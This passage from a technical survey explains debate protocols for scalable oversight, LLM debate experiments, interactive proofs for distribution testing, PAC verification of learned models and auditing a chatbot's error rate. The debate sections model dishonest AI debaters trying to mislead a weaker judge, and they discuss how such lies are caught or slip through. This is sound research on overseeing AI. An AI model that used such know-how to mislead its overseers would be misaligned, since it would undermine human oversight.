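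But a dishonest Bob can use the same move against a true claim. Suppose all 1,000 passages of a contract are sound, and Bob says that exactly one is bad but he does not know which. Bob's claim implies that the contract certainly fails, yet it gives each passage only a 0.1% chance of being bad, which is just 0.1 percentage points from the truth. The protocol therefore works only for claims that small errors in the individual answers cannot overturn. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The table shows the smallest possible ρ for three claims about 99 papers.

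| Claim | Answers that must change to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the papers support a theory, and 66 do | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| Most of the papers support a theory, and 50 do | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All 99 papers are sound | 1 of the 99 | 99 |

If Alice can answer all the subclaims in a ρ-stable decomposition with d levels, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, her expected payoff is at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times her rate of correct answers, plus a small error η. This upper bound does not require stability. An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable will lose, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims.

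Bob's estimates can take a lot of computation, growing as 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims at each level and η is the error. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion. η also has to be small compared with Alice's payoff, which is only 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and there are five levels. The guarantee holds on average over questions, and it assumes that Bob can adapt his strategy to Alice's.

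The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. The last three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error, and a July 2026 revision uses the new definition.

### Choosing the disputed point at random

Those three authors also co-wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which gives a simpler protocol for the same class of claims. In it, Bob chooses a subclaim at random. For example, Alice might claim that most of 99 papers are sound and support a theory, because 66 of them do.

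1. Bob calculates ρ from Alice's answers. If it is above an agreed limit, she loses at once.
2. Otherwise he picks one of her answers at random, giving more weight to answers that matter more. Here he picks one of the 66 papers, each with equal probability.
3. Alice breaks that subclaim down further, and they repeat the process until they reach a question that the judge can answer.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 answers are false, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. With three levels like this, Bob exposes her in a single debate with probability at least 1.7%, and over about 270 debates with probability 99%. The judge gives about 270 answers in total, while the full tree has 970,299 questions at the bottom. The result holds for every question individually, and each honest prover can follow the same strategy whatever the other does.

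Bob no longer has to know anything about the subject. He computes weights and draws at random, which the judge's own computer could do, so this version of debate is close to a spot check of a single prover. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition in the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues is in effect a special case of Li and colleagues' condition, with all answers weighted equally. The protocol of Li and colleagues is more flexible in one respect, because it needs only an agreed rule for combining subclaims, and Alice can choose the subclaims as she goes. A client with no complete program for judging a contract might still agree on such a rule.

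They also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box and the questions at the bottom are all different. In the example above, being right 99% of the time takes at least 58 questions, counting Bob's as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate the judge needs only one question because Bob has already gone through every step.

Further progress would have to exploit some structure in human judgement, or find a use for Bob's knowledge that gets around the limit. It is also unclear which real arguments are stable. Mathematical proofs usually are not, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing such steps to a proof checker and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. None of this would correct a systematic error in the judge's answers. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes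 good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions for debate to work.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The best-known experiments gave the judge a narrow but reliable way to check facts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text word for word.

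| Judge | Accuracy without debate or story | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

The quotation tool gives the judge query access to a fixed text, and the debaters choose the queries. The judge can use it to confirm that a sentence appears in the story, but not that the story never mentions something or that a sentence means the same in context as it does when quoted alone. For those claims, the judge relies on the other debater to produce the missing passage.

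Some of these gains come from the verified quotations rather than the contest between debaters, because the quotations give the judge parts of a story it hasn't read. Kenton and colleagues separated the two effects better in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). They compared debate with a single adviser who argued for a right or wrong answer assigned at random, and they added tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which no text was hidden. Debate beat the single adviser on every type of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when a text was hidden, but the results were mixed when the judge already had all the material.

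That pattern fits the theory, since debate is most useful when it directs the judge to an observation that the judge can make but would not have known to make. The physics debates of Barnes and Christiano had no hidden text to settle the dispute, and the dishonest side could do well in them. Li and colleagues describe the training of DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) as debate-like, because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Mathematics has no hidden text either, but everyone can see the whole proof, and its correctness does not depend on the outside world.

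Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, says supervisors would like to check things such as a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. Quotations could help them check part of such a report. If two models argue about whether a drug lowers blood pressure by five points on average, the judge could use a quotation tool to confirm what a published trial reported. But the judge could not use it to find out whether the trial's patients were typical of adults with hypertension, because most of those adults do not appear in any text the debaters could quote.

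## Sample access: verifying claims about a distribution

A verifier checking a claim about the average blood pressure of all adults with hypertension cannot look up that average, but it may be able to pick such adults at random and measure them. The claim is then about a probability distribution to which the verifier has only sample access. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) was the first paper to define interactive proofs for this setting.

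In their definition, the verifier knows the k possible outcomes and can draw independent samples from an unknown distribution D over them. The prover knows D completely and claims that D has some property.

- Completeness: if D has the property, some prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if D is at a total variation distance of at least ε from every distribution with the property, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

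Suppose an online shop lists a million products. A sample is the product sold in a randomly chosen sale, and D gives each product's share of sales. The shop claims that at most half of its products ever sell.

Chiesa and Gur give a simple proof for claims like this. The shop sends a list of 500,000 products, and the verifier rejects if it draws a sale of any product not on the list. If the claim is 1%-far from true, products missing from the list make up at least 1% of sales, whichever list the shop sends. A verifier that draws 110 sales therefore rejects such a claim with probability above 2/3. Without a prover, the number of samples the verifier needs grows almost in proportion to k.

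The drawback is the length of the list. Chiesa and Gur show that when the prover sends a single message, its length in bits times the number of samples must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. Because the samples don't depend on the message, a verifier without a prover could draw one set of samples and try every message the prover might send. There are 2^p possible messages of p bits, and drawing about p times as many samples makes errors rare enough that the verifier is unlikely to err on any of them.

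A full description of D helps the verifier less than a full copy of a string would. The verifier can check a copy of a string against the original in about 1/ε look-ups. Checking a description of a distribution against the real one can take on the order of √k/ε² samples, because the verifier can't look up how often a product sells.

### Why uniformity takes about √k samples

Suppose the shop claims that all its products sell equally often, so that sales are uniform over the catalogue. Chiesa and Gur show that no prover can reduce the number of samples needed to check this. They prove this for one-message proofs, but the argument also works for longer conversations.

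1. Take any protocol for verifying uniformity. What the honest prover does depends only on the distribution, and there is only one distribution for which the claim is true.
2. Everyone knows that distribution, so the verifier can run the honest prover's program itself. This may take a great deal of computation, but it takes no samples.
3. If sales are uniform, completeness says that this conversation ends in acceptance with probability at least 2/3. If they are far from uniform, it ends in rejection with probability at least 2/3, because soundness covers every prover, including one that the verifier runs itself.
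4. The verifier now has a test that uses no outside prover and the same number of samples as the protocol. Statisticians know that every such test needs on the order of √k/ε² samples.

The √k comes from counting repeats. Suppose the claim is false and only a randomly chosen half of the products sell, all equally often. When every product in a list of sales is different, the list looks the same whether half the catalogue sells or all of it, so only repeats help to tell the two cases apart. Any two sales are of the same product with probability one in a million if all the products sell, and two in a million if half of them do.

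| Sales drawn | Matching pairs if all products sell | Matching pairs if half sell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 |

These are averages. To keep both kinds of error down to one in three, the verifier needs about 1,430 sales. With 100 sales, it will almost always see no match in either case, so it will usually learn almost nothing.

Using two provers instead of one does not help if both may be dishonest. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, point out that the verifier could simulate all the honest provers in the same way.

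### Claims that ignore the names of the products

A prover is much more useful for other claims. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) studies label-invariant properties, which stay the same when the outcomes are renamed. Examples include the number of products that sell and the entropy, which measures how evenly sales are spread. The entropy is 19.9 bits if all million products sell equally often, and 18.9 bits if half of them sell equally often and the rest never sell. "Only odd-numbered products sell" is not label-invariant, because renumbering the catalogue could make it false.

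To decide a label-invariant claim, the verifier only needs to know how many products have each share of sales, not which products they are. Exact shares would be impractical to obtain, so the protocol puts products in the same bucket if their shares are within about 1% of each other. A million products need about 2,300 buckets, not counting those for shares too small to matter.

The verifier can handle the best-sellers by itself. At most 1,000 products can each account for one sale in a thousand or more, and it takes somewhat more than √k samples to estimate their shares. For the remaining products it needs the prover. The version in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) works roughly like this:

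1. The verifier tosses a coin for each entry in a long list. On heads it enters the product from a real sale, and on tails a product picked at random from the catalogue. It sends the list but not the coin tosses.
2. The prover labels every product on the list with its bucket, which amounts to stating its share of sales.
3. The verifier separates the real sales from the catalogue draws. For each label, the catalogue draws show how many products have it, and the real sales show what share of sales they account for. The verifier checks that these figures agree with the label.
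4. It counts the repeats among the real sales and checks that there are about as many as the labels imply.

The table below gives averages for a list of 10,000 real sales and 10,000 catalogue draws, where all products that sell are sold equally often.

| Products that sell | Prover's claim | Catalogue draws labelled as selling | Real sales labelled as selling | Matches implied by the labels | Matches found |
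|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| All | Half | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Half | All | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |

If all the products sell but the prover claims that half do, it has to label about half of the catalogue draws as products that never sell. Because it can't tell the catalogue draws from the real sales, it also gives that label to about 5,000 products that the verifier knows were sold.

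The opposite lie is harder to catch. If only half the products sell, the prover can still label everything on the list with a share of one in a million. Every catalogue draw and every real sale then has the same label, and the shares add up, so only the number of repeats is wrong. The prover can't hide this by mixing popular and unpopular products in one bucket, because uneven shares always produce more repeats than even ones. The true and claimed distributions are the two worlds from the uniformity argument, so no protocol for these claims can work with far fewer than √k samples.

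### How much the prover saves

In Herman and Rothblum's protocols, the number of samples, the length of the messages and the verifier's running time all grow roughly as √k. Without a prover, estimating the number of products that sell, the entropy or the distance from uniform takes on the order of k/log k samples. For a million products, √k is 1,000 and k/log k is about 72,000.

That comparison leaves out constants, powers of log k, and a factor that grows as the permitted error shrinks. If the protocol needed √k times the square of log k samples, that would be hundreds of thousands for a million products, and the verifier would probably need fewer working alone. The advantage is clearer in larger domains. For a trillion outcomes, √k is a million and k/log k is about 36 billion.

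The claims are also approximate. For claims about the number of products that sell, Herman and Rothblum assume that each of these products accounts for at least 1/k of all sales. Otherwise, a thousand products that each sold once in a billion sales would count towards the total but almost never appear in the samples.

In the 2022 protocol, the honest prover's running time grew roughly as k^(log k), which is more than 10^80 for a million outcomes. In the 2023 protocol, the honest prover's running time and number of samples are both about k, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it does little more work than it would need to find the answer itself.

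For properties that do depend on names, Herman and Rothblum used cryptography. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) covers every property that a computer can decide in polynomial time from a full description of the distribution, such as whether only odd-numbered products sell. The protocol's soundness is only computational, because it relies on collision-resistant hashing. Canonne and colleagues note that the verifier still needs at least about √k samples in all of this work.

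A verifier can need fewer samples if it can choose which part of the distribution they come from. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues let the verifier ask for a sample from a subset of its choice, for instance a random sale of either product 4117 or product 90210. If all products sell equally often, ten such sales will almost certainly include both products. If only half of the products sell, a randomly chosen pair has an even chance of containing exactly one that sells, and all ten sales will then be of that product. With this access, the number of samples in protocols with a prover can fall from about √k to a power of log k. A shop with searchable records could answer such requests, but there is usually no way to sample a natural process like this.

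### Proving that a distribution is not uniform

Canonne and colleagues found that if the prover makes the opposite claim, that sales are far from uniform, the number of samples the verifier needs does not grow with k. Their basic protocol uses the same trick as the proof that two graphs have different shapes.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret. On heads it draws a real sale, and on tails it picks a product at random from the catalogue.
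2. It sends the product to the prover.
3. The prover says whether the product came from a sale or from the catalogue.
4. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

Suppose half the products sell equally often and the other half never sell. The prover's best strategy is to answer "sale" whenever it receives a product that sells. It is right every time the coin lands heads. On tails it is right only if the product never sells, which happens half the time, so overall it is right with probability 3/4.

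If sales are uniform, a product drawn from the sales has the same distribution as one drawn from the catalogue, so the prover can only guess and is right with probability 1/2. In general, the best prover is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between D and the uniform distribution. In the non-uniform example, d is 1/2.

Repeating the protocol 80 times and requiring at least 51 right answers reduces both kinds of error to about 1%. On average, 40 of the rounds use a real sale and the other 40 use the catalogue. The number of sales needed would be the same for a catalogue of a trillion products.

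### What the buyer learns along the way

Repetition may give the verifier information that a seller of data might not want to reveal, because each time the verifier sends a product from the catalogue, the answer shows whether that product sells. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by making the honest prover's answers almost perfectly predictable before the repetition begins.

In the example, the verifier could send ten products at a time, either all from sales or all from the catalogue. An honest prover is wrong only if all ten catalogue products happen to sell, which has a probability of 1/1,024. The verifier therefore learns almost nothing from the answer except how the coin landed, which it already knew. A cheating prover would still be right only half the time. Requiring correct answers in seven such rounds exposes it with probability above 99% and uses 35 real sales on average.

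Batches alone are not enough if the false case includes slightly uneven distributions, because they magnify small distances too. Over ten draws, a distance of 0.05 can grow to 0.4. The full protocol therefore includes a step that shrinks distances. The verifier can toss two coins, send one product for each, and ask whether the coins match. This turns a distance of d into d², so 0.05 falls to 0.0025 while 0.5 falls only to 0.25. Alternating this step with batches pushes large distances towards 1 and small ones towards 0, provided the largest distance in the false case is smaller than the square of the smallest distance in the true case.

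The protection covers only verifiers that follow the protocol. A dishonest verifier could send products of its choice and learn from the answers which of them sell. Canonne and colleagues leave open which protocols can be made safe against this attack.

### Why reversing the claim changes the cost

Without a prover, "uniform" and "far from uniform" are equally hard to test, because the verifier can run the same test and reverse its answer. Once there is a prover, the difficulty depends on which of the two claims the honest prover has to defend.

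When the claim is that sales are uniform, the verifier can work out the honest prover's answers itself, because only one distribution fits the claim. The claim that only half the products sell fits a different distribution for each possible half. The honest prover's answers then depend on which half sells, and the verifier can't produce them because it doesn't know which half that is. The answers therefore give the verifier information that would have taken a great many samples to collect.

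Suppose sales are uniform, but a cheating prover claims that only a certain half of the products sell. About half of the real sales will fall outside that half, so the verifier needs to see only a few sales to catch the lie. Now suppose only half the products sell, but the prover claims they all do. It never has to say which half doesn't sell, so the verifier has nothing specific to check. The two claims about overdrawn accounts differed in the same way, because a prover can point to an overdrawn account but not to the absence of one.

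Debate can therefore let a judge check uniformity with only a few dozen sampled sales. If Alice says that sales are uniform and Bob denies it, the judge can run the coin protocol with Bob, who will fail if Alice is right and pass if sales are far from uniform. This doesn't contradict the result that extra provers don't help, because that result allows all the provers to be dishonest, while debate assumes that at least one is honest.

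The idea extends beyond uniformity. To verify that two features of a dataset are related, such as a customer's region and the product bought, the verifier draws two records. It sends either the region and product from the first record, or the region from the first and the product from the second. If the features are unrelated, a true pair looks the same as a mixed one. Canonne and colleagues also cover any class of distributions that the verifier can learn from few samples, such as those in which sales never rise from one catalogue number to the next. The verifier first finds a distribution that roughly fits its own samples and checks whether that distribution is far from the class. If it isn't, the prover must show that the real distribution is far from the one the verifier found. Verifying that a distribution belongs to such a class still takes about √k samples if the class includes the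 uniform distribution.

### Where would a buyer get the samples?

Canonne and colleagues object to most earlier work on practical grounds. They imagine a company trying to sell a dataset to a customer who wants evidence that it is worth buying. The earlier protocols require the customer to already have at least √k records from the same distribution. A customer who could easily collect that many might not need the seller. If the seller supplies them, it gives away a considerable part of its product to each potential buyer.

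They reply that a customer has little reason to ask for a proof of uniformity, since anyone can generate uniform noise without buying it. A seller is more likely to claim that the data contain unusual clusters or patterns, which amounts to claiming that the data are far from uniform. Checking that claim takes only a few dozen records, so the seller could commit to the dataset in advance and then release a small trusted sample from it.

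This can verify that the data are far from uniform, but a file that repeats one sale a million times also meets that condition. The customer probably wants to know whether the data contain a particular useful pattern, which may be much harder to verify. The seller's commitment to a file also doesn't make its contents true, so a customer who wants to know about real sales needs at least a few samples that the seller didn't influence.

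A customer buying from two sellers can check that their datasets differ, to avoid paying for the same data twice. Each seller knows only its own distribution.

1. The customer draws a product from one of the two datasets, chosen by a secret coin toss, and sends it to the first seller.
2. The first seller reports how common the product is in its data.
3. The customer passes the product and this figure to the second seller, who says which dataset it probably came from.

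If the datasets have the same distribution, the sellers are right only half the time, whatever they say. This again takes a constant number of samples. The simple version reveals one seller's figures to the other, but Canonne and colleagues also give a version that doesn't.

### Provers that have only samples themselves

All these protocols assume that the honest prover knows the distribution fully or has enough samples to learn it well. That is realistic for a shop with a record of every sale, but not for a hospital that wants to prove something about all adults with hypertension, because it has seen only some of them. Such a prover has more samples than the verifier but far fewer than k.

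*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) reports a negative result that Herman and Rothblum obtained in 2025. If the honest prover is also limited to far fewer than k samples, then for uniformity and many other natural properties, no protocol improves on what the verifier could do alone.

The opposite claim, that a distribution is far from uniform, is easier to verify. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum showed in 2025 that a prover with too few samples to learn the distribution can convince a verifier with too few samples to test for uniformity. The more samples one of them has, the fewer the other needs.

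A variant of the coin protocol shows how this is possible. Suppose again that half of a million products sell, all equally often, and that the prover has seen only 50,000 sales. It has seen about 9.5% of the products that sell, so it would do little better than guessing if it received one product at a time. But if the verifier sends 100 products at once, either all from sales or all from the catalogue, the prover will recognise about 9.5 on average if they came from sales and about 4.8 if from the catalogue. If it answers "sales" whenever it recognises at least seven, it is right about 83% of the time.

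Two such rounds are enough to keep both error probabilities below one in three. An honest prover gets both rounds right with probability 68%, and a prover who is lying about a uniform distribution gets both right with probability 25%. The verifier uses at most 200 real sales, compared with the roughly 1,430 it would need alone. If the prover had seen only 5,000 sales, the batches would have to be roughly ten times as large, and the verifier would save little or nothing.

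### Keeping the verifier's sample private

In several of these protocols, the verifier sends its own samples to an untrusted party. This matters if each sample is a patient's record, though it may not for sales of anonymous products. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) study how much harder verification would become if it had to protect those records.

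They use differential privacy, a standard measure of how much a computation reveals about any one person. A protocol is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of conversations by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. (This ε is unrelated to the distance in the definition of soundness.)

The efficient protocols depend on secrets. The verifier mixes real samples with decoys and hides which are which. Chiesa and Gur proved that this secrecy is essential. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier sends only random bits that are independent of its samples. They showed that in any such protocol, the number of bits exchanged multiplied by the number of samples must again be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. In classical interactive proofs, where both parties hold the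 input, public coins are almost as good as secret ones.

Du and colleagues show that strong privacy removes the advantage of secret coins, at least when the verifier sends one message and the prover replies once. If ε is at most about 1/√s, where s is the number of samples, and δ is small enough, then any private protocol of this kind can be turned into a public-coin protocol with about the same privacy and use of resources. This works because a very private message can hardly depend on which samples the verifier drew. A prover who knows the distribution can therefore use random bits supplied by the verifier to work out a message that the verifier might well have sent. The verifier then does not need to send anything about its samples.

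With 10,000 samples, 1/√s is 0.01, so, ignoring constants, one record may change the probabilities by only about 1%. Secret coins help again once ε is at least on the order of log s. But for 10,000 samples log s is about 9.2, which gives a patient very weak protection because one record can change a probability by a factor of 10,000.

Du and colleagues also consider local privacy, where the verifier adds noise to each record separately before sending it. Secret coins then stop helping at a much larger ε, about 1/√(log s) for s samples, which is 0.33 when s is 10,000.

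A verifier that needs strong privacy can use a public-coin protocol. *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) gives one for the same claims as the protocol with labelled products. According to Du and colleagues, it takes about k^(2/3) samples for k outcomes, or 10,000 for a million outcomes, while the version with secret coins takes about 1,000. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors, and nobody knows whether 10,000 can be reduced. The verifier sends nothing about its samples, so only its final decision to accept or reject could reveal anything about them. A general method protects that decision by using up to 1/ε times as many samples, and Du and colleagues found a method for Herman's protocol that needs fewer. An earlier version of their paper also made claims about private protocols with computational soundness, which they withdrew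 after finding an error.

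## Verifying models learned from or tested on the world's data

A seller who says that a model is 80% accurate is claiming that it gives the right answer in 80% of cases drawn from some distribution. A buyer who can collect cases from that distribution has sample access to it. Shafer (2026) describes such a sale in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, where the seller supposedly has good data and a good model and invites the buyer to try the model out.

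A delegation proof would show only that the seller ran its training program correctly. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out that such a proof cannot detect skewed training data, and that training can produce a poor model even when the data and the computation are flawless. They propose verifying the quality of the trained model instead, an approach they call PAC verification, after the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning.

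### Is 80% good?

The buyer can measure the model's accuracy without help. However complicated the model is, about 1,500 labelled cases are enough to measure an error rate near 20% to within two percentage points, 95% of the time. Finding out whether another model would have done better is much harder. An accuracy of 80% may be the best any model can do if the labels are partly random, but it is poor if a simple rule is right 99% of the time.

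PAC verification makes this comparison precise. It starts with a class H of hypotheses, which are rules that predict yes or no for every case. D is the unknown distribution of labelled cases, L_D(h) is the probability that hypothesis h is wrong about a random case, and L_D(H) is the lowest error that any hypothesis in the class can achieve. The verifier either rejects or outputs a hypothesis h, which should satisfy

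L_D(h) ≤ α · L_D(H) + ε

- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a hypothesis that satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier either rejects or outputs a hypothesis that satisfies the formula.

With α = 1 and ε = 0.02, an accepted hypothesis has an error rate at most two percentage points above that of the best in the class. With α = 2, the same ε and a best possible error of 10%, its error can be as high as 22%. If every hypothesis in the class is poor, a poor one can pass. Goldwasser and colleagues also require the honest prover to be efficient in both computing time and the number of examples it uses.

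If the buyer knows that the class contains a perfect rule, L_D(H) is zero and the buyer only has to measure the hypothesis's error. Otherwise the buyer has to estimate L_D(H), and a small sample can be very misleading. Suppose each hypothesis sets a cut-off age in each of 10,000 equally large districts and predicts that everyone at or above it has hypertension. If the buyer examines 100 random people, there is about a 60% chance that they all come from different districts. Some choice of cut-offs then fits all 100 people perfectly, even if hypertension has nothing to do with age.

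### Proving that no rule does much better

The prover can help with what Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss, which is evidence that every hypothesis in the class makes many errors. Take a single cut-off age and suppose that the adult population looks like this:

| Age | With hypertension | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 5% | 20% |
| 35 to 49 | 10% | 15% |
| 50 to 64 | 15% | 10% |
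| 65 and over | 20% | 5% |

The seller proposes a cut-off of 50. It misclassifies the younger people with hypertension and the older people without it, two groups that each make up 15% of adults, so its error is 30%. Any higher cut-off still misclassifies all the younger people with hypertension, and any lower one still misclassifies all the older people without it. Every cut-off therefore has an error of at least 15%, so the seller's error is at most twice that of the best cut-off.

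The buyer only has to check that each group makes up about 15% of adults, which takes a fixed number of examples. The method works for any population, because raising the cut-off enlarges the first group and shrinks the second until they balance. But it only gives α = 2. In this example, 50 is a better cut-off than 35 or 65, which both have errors of 35%, but the certificate does not show that.

With 10,000 districts, the seller sends a cut-off and two group sizes for each. The buyer can check all 20,000 sizes together by testing whether its own sample fits the seller's description of the population. As with other descriptions of distributions, the number of examples needed grows as the square root of the number of groups. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of cases for which its hypotheses can produce every combination of yes and no. It is 1 for a single cut-off and 10,000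 for separate cut-offs in 10,000 districts. For a fixed ε, verification takes about √d examples, here on the order of 100, while learning takes at least on the order of d, here 10,000. Estimating the lowest possible error without a prover takes almost as many examples as learning, so the saving comes from the prover's help.

### The limits of the saving

Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, showed that no class allows a much larger saving. When α = 1 and the distribution is unrestricted, the verifier always needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, while learning takes on the order of d/ε².

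The proof compares two worlds with the same 10,000 equally common cases, for which the class can produce every combination of labels. In the first world, the label is a fresh coin toss each time a case comes up, so every hypothesis is wrong half the time. In the second, each case has a preferred label that comes up 60% of the time, so the best hypothesis is wrong 40% of the time. A cheating prover in the second world can behave as an honest one would in the first and offer a hypothesis that is wrong half the time.

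The verifier has to tell the two worlds apart using its own examples. As in the test for uniform sales, only repeats help, because a single label doesn't show which label is more likely for that case. When a case comes up twice, its two labels agree with probability 50% in the first world and 52% in the second. Telling these apart with a one-in-three chance of error takes about 460 repeated pairs, so the verifier has to draw about 3,000 examples.

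Mutreja and Shafer also found a protocol with α = 1 for rules made of d intervals, such as "blood sugar between 4 and 6, or between 9 and 11".

1. The prover divides the range of measurements into many pieces with equal shares of the population and reports how many yes and no labels each contains.
2. The verifier tests this description against its own examples.
3. If the description passes, the verifier works out the best set of d intervals from it.

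The description leaves out where cases lie within each piece, but this matters little because ten intervals have 20 ends and can cut through at most 20 pieces. If there are 1,200 pieces, these 20 contain 1.7% of the population.

The verifier's saving comes at a high price for the honest prover. These are the orders of magnitude for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, without constants:

| | Formula | Examples |
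|---|---|---|
| Learning without a prover | d/ε² | 1 million |
| Verifier | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Honest prover | d² log(d/ε)/ε⁴ | 10 trillion |

The prover needs so many examples because the verifier's test may reject a description that is only slightly inaccurate. The theorem guarantees that the last figure is enough, but a better protocol might need far fewer. A seller who had learned a good rule from a million examples could not use this protocol to prove that the rule is good.

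For some classes, verifying a model takes about as much data as learning one. Suppose a shop can stock only half of its million products and wants the half that accounts for the most sales. If it can choose any half, learning a nearly optimal choice takes on the order of a million sales, and verifying one takes on the order of a thousand. Goldwasser and colleagues limit the choice to a random list of halves, with a VC dimension of about a thousand. Learning then takes about a thousand sales, apart from logarithmic factors. Verification still takes about a thousand, because the verifier has to find out which products are rarely sold, and the number of sales needed for that depends on the size of the catalogue.

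This result assumes the verifier must output a hypothesis from the class. A verifier that could choose any rule could say yes to every product and never miss a sale, but the shop couldn't act on that rule. Mutreja and Shafer think there are probably other classes for which no verifier can save much.

They also define a version of PAC verification for algorithms that are not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal rule. An accepted result can be at most ε worse than the algorithm's average result. Their protocol covers algorithms that use the data only through certain statistics, such as the shares of cases in combinations of d groups. Checking these shares to precision τ takes on the order of √d/τ² examples, compared with d/τ² for computing them. They say the definition would also be useful for neural networks, but give no protocol for them.

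### Provers that can run experiments

A prover may have better access to the world as well as more data. For example, a laboratory can test any combination of settings on a device, while its client has only a record of random settings and their results.

Suppose the device has 100 switches and a lamp, and the lamp is on when an odd number of certain hidden switches are on. The client wants to know whether switch 3 is one of them. It takes a random setting from its record, flips switch 3 and asks the laboratory whether the lamp is on at the new setting. If the answer differs from the recorded one, switch 3 is one of the hidden switches. The client mixes these questions with others whose answers it already knows, using unchanged settings from its record. A random setting with one switch flipped is still a random setting, so the laboratory can't tell which answers the client can check. If the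 laboratory answers 10% of the questions falsely, it has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 such checks.

Goldwasser and colleagues used this idea for functions built from a limited number of odd-or-even rules like this one. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone when the labels are noisy. In their protocol, the number of examples the client needs still grows with the number of switches. Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) removed that dependence in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*. Their client needs a constant number of random examples to find the odd-or-even rule that best matches the device, up to a small fixed error. Without a prover, that number would grow with the number of switches even if the client could run its own experiments.

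If the client wants the best rule that depends on only k switches, the verifier needs on the order of 2^k examples. For k = 5 that is about 32, whether the device has a hundred switches or a million. Another protocol covers rules that shallow circuits with odd-or-even gates can compute. Its guarantee is weaker because the verifier's error can exceed the lowest possible error by a factor that grows slowly with the number of inputs. But nobody knows how to learn this class efficiently from random examples, even when a perfect rule exists.

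These protocols assume that every setting is equally likely, which is reasonable for switches but rarely true of patients or customers. Gur and colleagues also have a protocol for any class and any distribution of inputs, which needs only a constant number of labelled examples if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. This is consistent with the √d/ε² bound because each input here has one fixed label, and the bound relies on labels that can change when the same case comes up again.

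### Testing only the differences that matter

In the protocol for intervals, the verifier needs only a rough description of the population. The description is good enough if every hypothesis has nearly the same error on it as on the real population, because the best hypothesis for one is then nearly the best for the other.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) study this weaker kind of agreement in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. They fix a class of yes-or-no rules and define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in how often any one rule in the class outputs yes. If the class contains every possible rule, this is the total variation distance.

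In one of their examples, doctors record n yes-or-no features of patients with a disease. In the general population, all combinations of features are equally common. The doctors want to know whether a short decision tree describes some group that is more common among the patients than in the general population. With 100 features, testing for every possible deviation from uniformity would take on the order of 2^50 patients, or about 10^15. If the decision trees have VC dimension d, a sample on the order of d/ε² is enough to find any tree whose group differs in frequency between the two populations by more than ε.

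Bun and colleagues describe such tests and PAC verification as mildly equivalent. A good test gives a verification protocol whose verifier needs few examples. Conversely, verification protocols of a certain kind give tests for a restricted set of distributions, so a lower bound for the tests also applies to the protocols. The bound they obtain depends on how well the class can fit random labels. They also find new protocols that work for any distribution, for unions of intervals and unions of rectangles in several dimensions.

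### Auditing a finished model

An auditor may only want to know how often a particular model gives bad answers, whether or not a better model exists. The auditor can measure this on its own, but doing so may be expensive if an expert has to judge every answer. Couteau and colleagues therefore count the cases the auditor collects separately from the answers it has to evaluate.

Suppose the owner of a medical chatbot claims that 20% of its answers are incomplete. The auditor should accept if the true rate is within one percentage point of the claim and reject if it is more than three points away. The gap between these limits, g, is 0.02. The simplest version of the protocol works as follows:

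1. The auditor collects about 1/g² = 2,500 random questions from patients and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the chatbot on all of them, has experts judge the answers and reports every verdict.
3. The auditor checks that the average of the verdicts is close to the claimed rate.
4. It picks about 1/g = 50 of the questions at random, has its own experts judge the answers and rejects if any verdict differs from the owner's.

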